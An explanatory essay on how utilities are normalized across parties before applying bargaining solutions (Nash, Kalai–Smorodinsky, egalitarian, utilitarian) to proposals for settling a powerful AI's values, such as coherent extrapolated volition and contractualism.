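# Normalizing utilities across parties before applying a bargaining solution to AI values

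## Bargaining over what an AI should pursue, and why utility has no natural unit

Normalizing utilities means choosing a numerical scale for each party's preferences so that different parties' numbers can be used in the same sum or equation. The need arises in proposals to decide what a powerful AI should pursue by working out the agreement that all affected parties would reach in a hypothetical bargain. A party may be a person, a group or a value system, and its preferences over outcomes are represented by a set of numbers called a utility function. Preferences alone don't give different parties' numbers a common unit, and under some bargaining rules the agreement depends on which units are chosen.

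### Why settle an AI's values by agreement

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, so far as their wishes then agreed. He argued, in part, that programmers have no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else, and that an AI that ran on its builders' values would give everyone else a reason to fight over how it starts out. Under his proposal, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%, so it is not a majority vote.

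A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, relies more on agreement before the result is known. Alice and Bob may expect their idealized wishes to conflict, but until someone computes the result, Alice can give Carol little reason to favour Alice's wishes over Bob's, so counting everyone's wishes is the obvious option to agree on. A reader's comment on the same page objects that some people would rather weight by present influence or count everyone who has ever lived, and that equal weights take a great deal of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators.

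For the conflicts that remain, Arbital uses the idea of a parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched for the problem of how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. He offered it as a metaphor rather than an exact method. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specified the rules. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the AI version, the delegates represent people instead of theories. A minority that cares intensely about animals can use most of its limited influence on that issue and give way on others. Few other people would gain much from hurting animals, so the minority should get its way.

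The recent version drops the extrapolated future selves. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would make. Such an agreement leaves each party better off than its best outside option, and no party simply imposes its view on the rest. Working out the full bargain usually takes too many resources, so the AI would choose among shortcuts such as a fixed rule or a simulated negotiation. These shortcuts are meant to approximate a formal bargaining solution from economics.

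Sometimes actual parties would bargain over what an AI should pursue. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two nations that might deploy one powerful AI together, and a couple who buy a household robot. If the parties find it too hard to agree on how much the machine should serve each of them, they may get separate machines. For nations, that could mean an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe.

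### From lotteries to numbers

A bargaining theory needs more than each party's ranking of outcomes, because a ranking doesn't determine how the party would choose between gambles. Suppose Alice prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, and the sea to a week at home. She can choose the sea for certain or a lottery that gives the mountains with probability *p* and home otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the sea when *p* is close to 0. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at *p* = 0.7. If we assign home a utility of 0 and the mountains a utility of 1, the sea gets 0.7, the expected utility of the lottery she finds equally good.

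Those three numbers predict her choice between any two lotteries over the three weeks, because she takes the one with the higher expected value. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, lists the assumptions this prediction requires. A person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons are transitive. For any prospect ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is equally good. Replacing one part of a lottery with something equally desirable does not change how desirable the lottery is.

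The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. If we assign 20 to home and 120 to the mountains, the sea gets 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 90. A fair coin toss between mountains and home is worth 0.5 on the old scale and 70 on the new one, so Alice prefers the sea on both. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Changing from one to the other is called rescaling, and it preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On either scale, the step from home to the sea is seven thirds the size of the step from the sea to the mountains. It is therefore meaningful to say that the first step matters more than twice as much to Alice as the second, and her choices between lotteries can confirm this.

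Preferences don't determine whether an outcome matters more to one person than to another. Suppose Bob is to travel with Alice, and he would rather stay at home than go to the sea. On Alice's first scale the trip is a gain of 0.7, and on some scale for Bob it is a loss of 0.35, so it seems to matter twice as much to Alice as to Bob. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by 4 changes none of his choices, but his loss becomes 1.4, and the trip now seems to matter twice as much to him as to her. No choice that either of them could make, over any lotteries, would show which description is right. As far as preferences go, "twice as much to Alice as to Bob" is therefore neither true nor false. We can also make Bob look better or worse off than Alice by adding a constant to his numbers, and Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, accordingly calls comparisons of absolute utility levels between people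 "meaningless".

Alice's and Bob's preferences don't identify any outcome as equally good for both, so we can't match their utility scales the way we can match two thermometers by putting them in the same water. Other information might provide a common unit, such as money. Peitler allows for adding raw utilities when they express what people would pay for an outcome, and Nash used money as an approximate measure for people whose utility rises roughly in line with it.

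The proposals for AI share this gap. Yudkowsky's strong 10% can outweigh a weak 60% only if someone has compared strength across people. Levine and colleagues suggest that a system might weight everyone's welfare equally by default, but equal weights can't be applied until welfare has a unit. Their formula for choosing a shortcut has the same problem, though it is harder to see. The formula multiplies the parties' utility gains and subtracts the effort of working out the answer. If one party's numbers are multiplied by 1,000, the product grows a thousandfold but the effort term doesn't change. A demanding simulated negotiation may then seem worth running when a simple rule seemed good enough before, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

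Parliamentary delegates never have to state how much they care about an outcome as a number, but the trades they accept imply one. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else punished as harshly as possible. Delegates must bargain as if each vote had a chance of deciding the outcome, so the other delegates weigh a certain but lesser punishment against a small chance of the worst one. If the worst is bad enough, a victim counts as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and their own favourite future. The negotiating rules have therefore introduced a measure of how much people care, and that measure depends on the worst outcome a vote could bring about.

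One response is to ask the parties for less information. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) considers a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the present proposal. The paper points out that people may have a clear idea of the outcome they want and still find it hard to put a number on an arbitrary one.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

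A graph with one party's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical shows each outcome as a point. The **feasible set** is every pair of utilities the parties can get from an available outcome or lottery. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. In one possible trade, Bill receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him, and gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him. Jack receives goods worth 9 to him and gives up goods worth 4. Their net gains put the trade at the point (12, 5). This doesn't show that Bill did better than Jack, because Nash says that the two utility functions are arbitrary, and tripling Jack's numbers would move the point to (12, 15).

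Bill and Jack could also choose between two trades by tossing a coin. The feasible set therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Critch observes that an AI can do the same by drawing a random number before it first acts and using it to choose which of two policies to follow from then on.

The **Pareto frontier** is the part of the feasible set where no party can gain without another losing. The **disagreement point** lists the utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo and considers only problems in which some feasible point is better for both parties. The zero of each utility scale is arbitrary, so Nash and Roth both set it at the disagreement point. This fixes the constant *b*, but the multiplier *a* can still be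 chosen independently for each party.

A **bargaining solution** is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and selects an outcome, or several tied ones. A **normalization** is a rule that picks one utility function to represent each party's preferences. For example, Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, assign 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to the best.

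Choosing the disagreement point is itself a hard problem. A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 accepts Cederborg's objection to one candidate, a lottery over who becomes dictator. With that disagreement point, if 1% of the population wanted to harm the rest, they could claim the entire future in exchange for not doing so. We assume here that the parties have already agreed on a disagreement point.

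### Dividing the accessible universe

Two parties, A and B, are dividing the accessible universe, meaning all the matter, energy and space that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Its total size is set to 1. A receives a share *s* and B receives the remaining 1 − *s*. A's utility is *s*, and B's is √(1 − *s*). If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

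The formulas imply different attitudes to risk. A is indifferent between a guaranteed half of the universe and a coin toss for all or nothing. B would accept a guaranteed quarter instead of the same toss, since √0.25 = 0.5. Each additional galaxy adds the same amount to A's utility but less and less to B's.

| A's share | A's utility | B's utility | B's utility, multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
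| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns describe the same preferences. Both parties score 1 when they get everything only because of how the formulas are written, so the equal scores are no evidence that owning the universe would be equally good for both. If *x* is A's utility and *y* is B's, the Pareto frontier is the curve *x* + *y*² = 1. It bulges outwards, so for any coin toss between two different divisions, there is a fixed division that both parties prefer.

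The example is simpler than any real case because A and B each care only about the size of their own share. Many people also care what happens in the parts of the world that others control, so an agreement could leave them worse off without changing their own share.

### Adding and equalizing

Once each party has a definite utility function, one way to choose an outcome is to add the utilities and pick the outcome with the largest total. This choice depends on the units of each utility function but not on its zero point, because adding a constant to A's utility raises the total for every outcome by the same amount. The units determine how large a gain to B makes up for a given loss to A.

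In a well-known argument for adding utilities, the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms as an individual's, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem does not identify the weights, as Peitler and Schlag point out. Normalization can supply them, because doubling A's utility has the same effect on the sum as doubling A's weight. The argument also assumes that the parties agree about the facts. Critch proves that when their beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum can select a policy even though both parties expect another to be better for them.

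The other option is to choose the best outcome at which the parties' utilities are equal. The zeros then matter as well as the units, because adding a constant to one party's utility changes which outcomes count as equal. If each party's zero is set at the disagreement outcome, the rule equalizes their gains over disagreement.

Adding utilities and equalizing them can lead to different choices even when the numbers are the same. Peitler imagines an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to either Alice or Bob, each of whom has utility 1 with the item and 0 without it. If the arbitrator adds their utilities, giving the item to either person totals 1, and a coin toss has the same expected total, ½ + ½ = 1, so all three options tie. If the arbitrator equalizes their expected utilities, the coin toss is the only one of the three that qualifies, because it gives each person ½.

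Peitler sides with adding utilities. An arbitrator who obeys the usual axioms values the toss at the average of its two results, so cannot value it above both. Others reply that fairness requires an equal chance, and that the axioms should give way. Peitler answers that the toss appeals to people for other reasons: they like to see that they had a chance, a toss is a natural way to break a tie, and it restrains a biased arbitrator. These reasons may explain much of the intuition, but they will not persuade someone who thinks the loser was owed a chance even if the toss was secret and the arbitrator was perfectly fair.

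If we double Bob's utilities, the item is worth 2 to him and 1 to Alice. Adding then gives Bob the item with certainty, because 2 is greater than 1. Equalizing gives it to Alice with probability ⅔ and to Bob with probability ⅓, so that each has an expected utility of ⅔. Similarly, when the accessible universe is being divided, multiplying B's utility by a number greater than 1 moves resources towards B under adding and away from B under equalizing.

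## Which bargaining solutions change when a party's utility is rescaled

A bargaining solution is **scale invariant** if rescaling a party's utility never changes the outcome it selects. Rescaling B's utility changes the number assigned to that outcome, but B still gets the same galaxies. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) divides the best-known solutions by whether they have this property. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, so they make sense even if comparing two people's utilities is meaningless. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need a common scale, such as what each party would pay.

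We can state all four solutions in terms of gains over the disagreement point. Let *g* be A's gain and *h* be B's. Adding a constant to B's utility leaves *h* unchanged, while multiplying B's utility by *k* turns *h* into *kh*, so only the multiplier can change the outcome a solution selects.

### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product *gh*, among outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. Multiplying B's utility by *k* turns every product *gh* into *kgh*, so the same outcome still has the largest product. In Nash's barter example, the solution is the trade that gives Bill and Jack gains of 12 and 5, with a product of 60. Tripling Jack's utilities raises that product to 180, but it also triples the product of every other trade.

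When A and B divide the accessible universe, the product is *s*√(1 − *s*), which is largest at *s* = ⅔, so A gets 66.7% and B gets 33.3%. At that division, moving a further 1% of the universe to A would raise A's utility and lower B's by about 1.5% each. The Nash solution balances these percentage changes, and a percentage change in a party's gain is the same in any unit.

Nash derived the product from assumptions about what rational bargainers would accept:

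- **Efficiency.** No feasible outcome is better for both parties than the one selected.
- **Symmetry.** If the feasible set looks the same when the parties swap places, their gains are equal. Nash reads this as equal bargaining skill.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes become unavailable but the selected one does not, it remains the selected one.

He also assumes scale invariance, without listing it as an axiom. He notes that the graph of feasible utilities is fixed only up to changes of scale, then chooses a scale that suits the proof. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies compromise between agents too far apart to communicate, and he lists invariance as a separate axiom.

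The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the outcome with the largest product sits at (1, 1). In the example, A's utility is multiplied by 1.5 and B's by about 1.73. On the new scales, all feasible points lie on or below the line *g* + *h* = 2, where the total gain is 2. If a feasible point were above the line, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1, but 1 is the largest feasible product.

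Nash then draws a large square around them, with one side on that line, placed so that swapping the parties leaves it unchanged. If every point in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Removing the infeasible points leaves (1, 1) available, so it is still the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Undoing the rescaling recovers the division of two thirds to one third.

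A model of haggling leads to the same result. The parties take turns proposing a division, and each time one of them refuses, the talks collapse with probability *p* and both get nothing. A will accept any offer worth at least (1 − *p*) times what A would get from its own next proposal, so B offers exactly that, and A sets its offers to B in the same way. If *p* is 10%, A proposes 70.1% of the universe for itself and B proposes 63.1% for A. If *p* is 1%, the proposals give A 67.0% and 66.3%.

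The product of *g* and *h* is the same for both proposals, because going from A's to B's multiplies *g* by 1 − *p* and divides *h* by 1 − *p*. As *p* shrinks, both proposals approach the Nash solution, a result that Treutlein credits to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986). The units don't affect the result because each party only compares a certain deal with a gamble over its own prospects, and nobody has to compare A's utility with B's.

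### The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions

According to Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, bargainers who compare their utilities may want either to maximize the total or to share the gains equitably. The utilitarian solution maximizes the total, and the egalitarian solution gives the parties equal gains.

The egalitarian solution is the best outcome at which *g* = *h*. In the example, *s* = √(1 − *s*), which gives A 61.8% of the universe and each party a utility of 0.618. If we multiply B's utility by ten, the same division gives A 0.618 and B 6.18. B's share then has to fall until the gains are equal again, at *s* = 10√(1 − *s*). This gives A 99.0% of the universe, B less than 1%, and each party a utility of 0.990.

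The egalitarian solution comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. A proportional solution keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, and the egalitarian solution sets that ratio to one to one. Multiplying B's utility by ten and then equalizing gains selects the outcome where A gains ten times as much as B on the original scales. Applying the egalitarian solution without a reason for the scales therefore means choosing the ratio arbitrarily.

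Kalai argues for these solutions by considering negotiation in steps. Suppose A and B first divide only half of the universe, then treat that division as the disagreement point when they bargain over the whole. Under the egalitarian rule, each party's utility rises by 0.366 in the first round and 0.252 in the second, and A's final share is 61.8%, the same as in a single bargain. Under the Nash solution, A's final share would be 60.7% after the two rounds, compared with 66.7% in a single bargain. The egalitarian rule therefore gives the parties no reason to dispute how the negotiation is divided into steps, provided they have already agreed on how to scale their utilities.

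The utilitarian solution maximizes *g* + *h*, again among outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. In the example, the total *s* + √(1 − *s*) is largest when A has 75% of the universe, because at that point a little more of the universe would add the same amount to either party's utility. Multiplying B's utility by *k* changes the total to *g* + *kh*, so B's gains count *k* times as much. With *k* = 10, even the last galaxy adds five times as much to B's utility as it would to A's, so B gets everything.

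Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for adding utilities, but some arguments are specific to bargaining. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2009) cites one that Roger Myerson published in 1981. Suppose the parties don't yet know which bargaining problem they will face. They can agree now on a plan for each possibility, or wait until they know the problem and bargain then. The utilitarian rule gives the same result either way, because the expected total is an average of the totals for each problem, and maximizing each total maximizes the average. Myerson proved that no other bargaining solution has this property.

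The two scale-dependent solutions, utilitarian and egalitarian, are closely related. Rachmilevitch (2021), in *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, gives a set of axioms that only the utilitarian solution satisfies. One of them requires efficiency whenever a single outcome would give every party its best result. If we replace that axiom with a weak form of efficiency for all problems, the egalitarian solution is the only other one that qualifies.

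### Why equalizing and adding move in opposite directions

An exercise in Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* isolates the effect of scale. Two people divide $100. The first has utility √*x* for *x* dollars and the second has 2√*x*, so they have the same preferences over money and over gambles. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each person $50. The utilitarian solution gives the first person $20 and the second $80, and the egalitarian solution reverses those amounts.

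Because of the factor of 2, each dollar produces more utility in the second person's hands, which is a reason to give that person more if the aim is a large total. The second person also needs fewer dollars to reach any given level of utility, which is a reason to give them less if the aim is equal levels. Moulin states that this pattern is general, so a party would want to inflate its scale when the arbitrator maximizes total utility and shrink it when the arbitrator equalizes utilities.

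The table shows A's percentage of the accessible universe for several multipliers of B's utility.

| B's utility multiplied by | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 9.5 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 39.0 | 93.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 82.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 99.0 | 0 |

As the multiplier increases from 1 to 2, A's egalitarian share rises and its utilitarian share falls. They are equal at a multiplier of about 1.155, where both rules give A 66.7%, the same as its Nash share. This is the rescaling from Nash's proof, since 1.73 divided by 1.5 is 1.155. At (1, 1) the gains are equal and their total is as large as it can be, so both rules select that point. Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with showing in 1959 that such a rescaling exists.

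Rachmilevitch argues for the Nash solution by considering parties who can't choose between the utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of utilities, and the egalitarian solution, which equalizes them. They might at least insist that each party get no less than the lower of its utilities under the two solutions. When utilities are scaled so that the two solutions coincide, this guarantees each party its Nash utility. Because the Nash outcome is efficient, no other outcome gives both parties that much. A scale-invariant rule that selects the Nash outcome on one scale must select it on every scale. Rachmilevitch proves that, for two parties, the Nash solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule that always satisfies this guarantee, and that no scale-invariant rule always satisfies it for three or more parties.

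The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution breaks the guarantee in the example. At a multiplier of 1.155, maximizing the sum of utilities and equalizing them both give A 66.7%, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 61.8%. Whether this counts against the solution depends on whether the guarantee matters on a scale that nobody had a reason to choose.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not change when a party's utility is rescaled. It equalizes each party's gain as a fraction of the greatest gain that party could get. Let *G* be the greatest gain A could get from any agreement that leaves B no worse off than disagreement, and let *H* be the corresponding gain for B. The solution is the best outcome at which *g*/*G* = *h*/*H*. It is easy to mistake for a scale-dependent rule because it also makes two numbers equal and, in the running example, selects the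 same division as the egalitarian solution.

If we multiply B's utility by *k*, B's fraction becomes *kh*/*kH*, and the *k* cancels. This is Moulin's whole proof of invariance. In the example, the greatest gains are both 1, so equal fractions and equal gains both give A 61.8%. If we multiply B's utility by ten, B's greatest gain becomes 10, and equal fractions require *s* = 10√(1 − *s*)/10. This simplifies to the original equation, so A still gets 61.8%. Under the egalitarian solution, A's share rises to 99.0%.

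We can therefore compute the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by dividing each party's gains by its greatest possible gain and then applying the egalitarian rule. This built-in normalization cancels any multiplier on a party's utility. After the division, equal gains also mean equal losses, where a party's loss is how far it falls short of its best result. Rachmilevitch shows that, for two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always gives each party at least the smaller of what it would get under equal gains and under equal losses.

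The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each party's ideal, even when the parties would never agree to anything close to it. Suppose a physical obstacle prevents B from using more than half of the universe. None of the four solutions gave B more than half on the original scale, so every division they selected is still possible. The Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions still give A 66.7%, 61.8% and 75%. But B's greatest possible gain has fallen from 1 to √0.5, or about 0.71, so any given share now provides a larger fraction of that gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore raises A's share from 61.8% to 73.2%.

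Moulin shows that, with two parties, both scale-invariant solutions give each party at least half of its greatest possible gain. A fair coin toss over who gets their best result would give each party exactly half in expectation. The scale-dependent solutions don't guarantee this minimum. After the tenfold rescaling, the egalitarian solution leaves B with about a tenth of its greatest gain, and the utilitarian solution leaves A with none.

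### Independence or monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that four axioms determine a unique solution to two-person bargaining, which differs from Nash's. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with **individual monotonicity**. Suppose new outcomes become available that leave A's greatest possible gain unchanged, and that for each gain A could get, the most B can get is at least as high as before. Individual monotonicity requires that B's gain should not fall.

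In one of Moulin's examples, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence. Ann and Bob share 10 grams of vitamin X and 10 grams of vitamin Y, and both need a compound that the body makes from either. At first, a gram of either vitamin seems to give each of them one unit of the compound, so the fair result is 10 units each. They then learn from tests that Bob gets only half a unit from a gram of Y. They can still have 10 units each if Bob takes all of X and Ann takes all of Y. The discovery only rules out some other outcomes, such as 20 units for Bob.

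The Nash solution therefore stays at (10, 10). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 11.4 units for Ann and 8.6 for Bob, because Bob's maximum has dropped from 20 to 15 while Ann's is still 20. Bob loses some of one vitamin because he has become worse at using the other, which he wasn't going to receive.

Moulin finds this unappealing when the numbers measure a need, but plausible when they measure tastes. He replaces the vitamins with ten free meals at each of two restaurants, only one of which lets Bob smoke. If Bob enjoys a meal with cigarettes as much as two without, it may be fair for Ann to have all ten meals at the restaurant where he can't smoke and one at the other, while he has the remaining nine.

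Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would settle on some outcome from a wide range of options, they should be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue some of the options they would reject. Ruling those out shouldn't change the result. A critic can reply that rejected options still matter, because someone who gives up an excellent outcome has made a larger concession than someone who never had one to give up.

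The Nash solution, in turn, fails individual monotonicity. Suppose Alice and Bob get nothing if they disagree, and can choose among three plans or any lottery over them. The plans give Alice and Bob utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), and both solutions select the third. Then a fourth plan, worth (100, 70), becomes available. The most that either person could get is still 100, but whatever utility Alice gets, Bob can now get at least as much as before. If Alice gets 75, a lottery that includes the new plan can give Bob 77.5. If Alice gets 100, Bob can get 70 instead of nothing.

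The Nash solution moves to the fourth plan, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. Bob drops from 75 to 70 even though his opportunities have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution chooses Bob's favourite with 23% probability and the fourth plan otherwise, which raises both people to 76.9.

The same three original plans show why monotonicity leads to equal fractions. In any two-party problem rescaled so that each party's greatest gain is 1, let (*t*, *t*) be the best outcome with equal gains. If only (1, 0), (0, 1), (*t*, *t*), lotteries over them and anything worse were feasible, the problem would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry would select (*t*, *t*). Adding back the remaining outcomes leaves both greatest gains at 1, so by monotonicity neither party may get less than *t*. Since (*t*, *t*) is on the Pareto frontier of the full problem, no other outcome qualifies. This proof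 needs an axiom about adding outcomes because it starts from a symmetric set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's proof starts from a larger symmetric set that encloses the feasible set and so needs an axiom about removing outcomes.

Treutlein favours the Nash solution. He finds independence appealing and doubts that a party with a better ideal deserves a better deal when there is no common currency for splitting the gains. He also notes that the Nash solution has more support from models of actual bargaining. That support matters more to someone predicting what bargainers will do than to an arbitrator deciding what would be fair.

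Individual monotonicity also protects Bob only if the most that Alice could get stays the same. Moulin describes two producers, Jones and Smith, who share 12 hours of labour and 12 hours of machine time. Jones needs two hours of machine time for each hour of labour, and Smith needs the reverse. Their positions are symmetric, and they can both reach a utility of 8. If the machine time doubles to 24 hours, the frontier becomes a straight line from 24 for Jones alone to 12 for Smith alone. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then give Jones 12 and Smith 6, so Smith's utility falls from 8 to 6 even though there are more resources to share.

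This would happen under either axiom. If we halve Jones's numbers, the new frontier runs from (12, 0) to (0, 12) and the problem is symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric rule selects (6, 6). If the rule is also scale invariant, it must select (12, 6) on the original scale. A rule that never harms anyone when resources grow must therefore lack efficiency, symmetry or scale invariance. The egalitarian solution lacks scale invariance. It keeps both producers at 8, leaves the additional machine time unused, and assumes that 8 for Jones and 8 for Smith are the same amount.

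## Whether ignoring the scale of utility is a merit

### The argument for scale invariance

A utility function represents only a party's preferences, so rescaling it does not change the information it contains. A rule meant to respond only to the parties' preferences must therefore select the same outcome before and after rescaling. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

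Critics can hardly deny that the two sets of numbers are equivalent, but they can deny that a rule should respond only to preferences. They can also object that the axiom covers more than changes of unit. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) observe that a theory that uses only utilities and ignores their scale must also ignore some real differences in what the parties are bargaining over.

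*Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) gives an example in which Alice and Bob care only about their own expected winnings. In the first problem, they can divide $4 or get nothing. In the second, Alice can get up to $16 and Bob still at most $4, and Alice gains $4 for each dollar Bob gives up. If we count Alice's winnings in the second problem in units of $4, the two problems have the same graph. Symmetry and efficiency give each of them $2 in the first problem, so scale invariance requires $8 for Alice and $2 for Bob in the second. De Clippel objects that a graph of utilities doesn't show whether the units have changed or the stakes have, and that there is no straightforward argument for treating both changes alike. He doesn't call the resulting division unfair.

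He then derives the Nash solution without this assumption, by stating the axioms in terms of goods and preferences instead of utilities. The main axiom he adds is that the solution must not depend on how the parties rank unavailable outcomes. Only the Nash solution satisfies both this axiom and his versions of Nash's other axioms. Someone who believes that there is nothing to utility beyond preferences can therefore defend the Nash solution without mentioning a utility scale.

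The added axiom has a drawback, though. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a prize for A, a different prize for B, or nothing for either, along with lotteries over these. Each party wants only the highest chance of its own prize. The Nash solution is a fair coin toss, even if A's prize is an apple and B's is a drug that B needs to survive. B would give up a house for the drug and A would give up very little for the apple, but the axiom excludes this evidence because giving up a house isn't one of the possible outcomes.

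### Strength of concern and side payments

Scale-invariant rules still take into account how much a party cares about one question relative to another. Suppose A and B must settle two questions. 90% of A's utility depends on the first question and 10% on the second, and the reverse is true for B. The Nash solution lets each party decide the question it cares about more, which gives each of them 90% of its possible utility. But the rule ignores how much the two questions together matter to A compared with B. The agreement would be the same if both questions were trivial to A and desperately important to B. Yudkowsky's comparison between a strong preference held by a few people and a weak one held by many requires this missing information.

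If utilities represent what the parties would pay, and not only their preferences, scale invariance no longer follows from what the utilities represent. Rachmilevitch suggests that it can still serve as a principle of justice, under which your share of a pie shouldn't depend on how intensely the other person wants it.

A discussion post, *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, gives an extreme example. Alice and Bob must split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Both value money in proportion to the amount. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. Maximizing total dollars would give Bob every token. Equalizing dollars would give Alice almost every token and, if tokens can be split finely enough, leave each of them with about $1. Rachmilevitch's principle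 of justice protects Alice from getting no tokens and Bob from getting almost none.

The equal split of tokens still looks wasteful. The post attributes this to the description of the feasible set, which omits the option for Bob to keep all the tokens and pay Alice. If payments are possible, the two can divide $1 billion however they like, so the Pareto frontier is a straight line and both scale-invariant solutions give each of them $500 million. Bob gains as much as before, while Alice's gain rises from 50 cents.

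The rule remains scale invariant throughout. The payments work because Alice and Bob both reveal how much they value tokens in terms of money. A reader objects that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate for tokens. The post's author replies that the surplus requires both parties' agreement and that Bob's better rate was luck. The author adds that if Bob had paid to acquire the rate, he should recover that cost before they split the rest.

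Measuring an outcome in money does not show whether it matters more to one party than to the other. As Nydegger and Owen (1974) note in *Two-person bargaining*, a dollar might mean more to a destitute person than a million dollars to a billionaire. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, separates three questions: whether we can measure one person's utility, whether we can compare it with another's, and whether the two people have something like money to transfer. Side payments require something like money, but the ability to make them does not show that the parties' utilities can be compared.

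They also require something to pay with, and if A and B are already dividing the entire accessible universe, nothing is left to serve as money. The post suggests parties could instead trade the weights a shared AI gives to their utilities. It builds on Critch's design, in which a party gains weight when its predictions are better than the others'.

### The weights implied by the Nash solution

The Nash solution doesn't need a comparison of the parties' utilities as an input, but its result implies a comparison. On the scales used in Nash's proof, the Nash outcome both maximizes the total and equalizes the gains. Those scales weight each party's utility by 1 divided by its gain at the solution. In the running example, A gains 0.667 and B gains 0.577, so the weights are 1.5 and 1.73.

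Nydegger and Owen point out that no other ratio of weights makes efficiency and equity coincide. Shapley turned this into a test for any number of parties, in which an outcome is acceptable only if some set of weights makes it both efficient and equitable. As the game theorist Robert Aumann describes the procedure, we choose weights, pretend that the parties can hand weighted utility to one another like money, and work out how they would share the total. If they can reach that division without transfers, the outcome passes. Aumann lists the Nash solution as a special case.

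In the running example, with weights of 1 and 1, the largest total is 1.25, so an equal division would give each party 0.625. But if A gets 0.625, only 0.375 of the universe is left for B, whose utility is then √0.375, or 0.612. The division isn't feasible, so these weights fail. With weights of 1.5 and 1.73, the largest total is 2, and each party can have 1 without any transfer.

Economists generally thought that comparing people's utilities was an unsound basis for a theory of group behaviour. Shapley agreed that a theory shouldn't start from such comparisons, but argued that they properly enter as a "derivative concept". When parties bargain, they have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want, so on his view their agreement provides the comparison.

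The token example shows that the comparison may have little to do with how much each party wants something. Without payments, Alice gains 50 cents and Bob gains $500 million, so a dollar for Alice has a billion times the weight of a dollar for Bob. With payments, both gain $500 million and the weights are equal. The weights change because Bob can now pay Alice, although neither of them wants anything more or less than before.

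The weights also depend on the disagreement point. Suppose that A would hold a quarter of the accessible universe if the talks failed, while B would still get nothing. The Nash solution then gives A 75% instead of 66.7%. Each party gains 0.5 over disagreement, so both weights are 2, whereas B's weight was about 15% higher than A's before. Neither party's preferences over resources have changed. If A's quarter came from a threat to seize it, the threat has reduced the weight on B's utility relative to A's.

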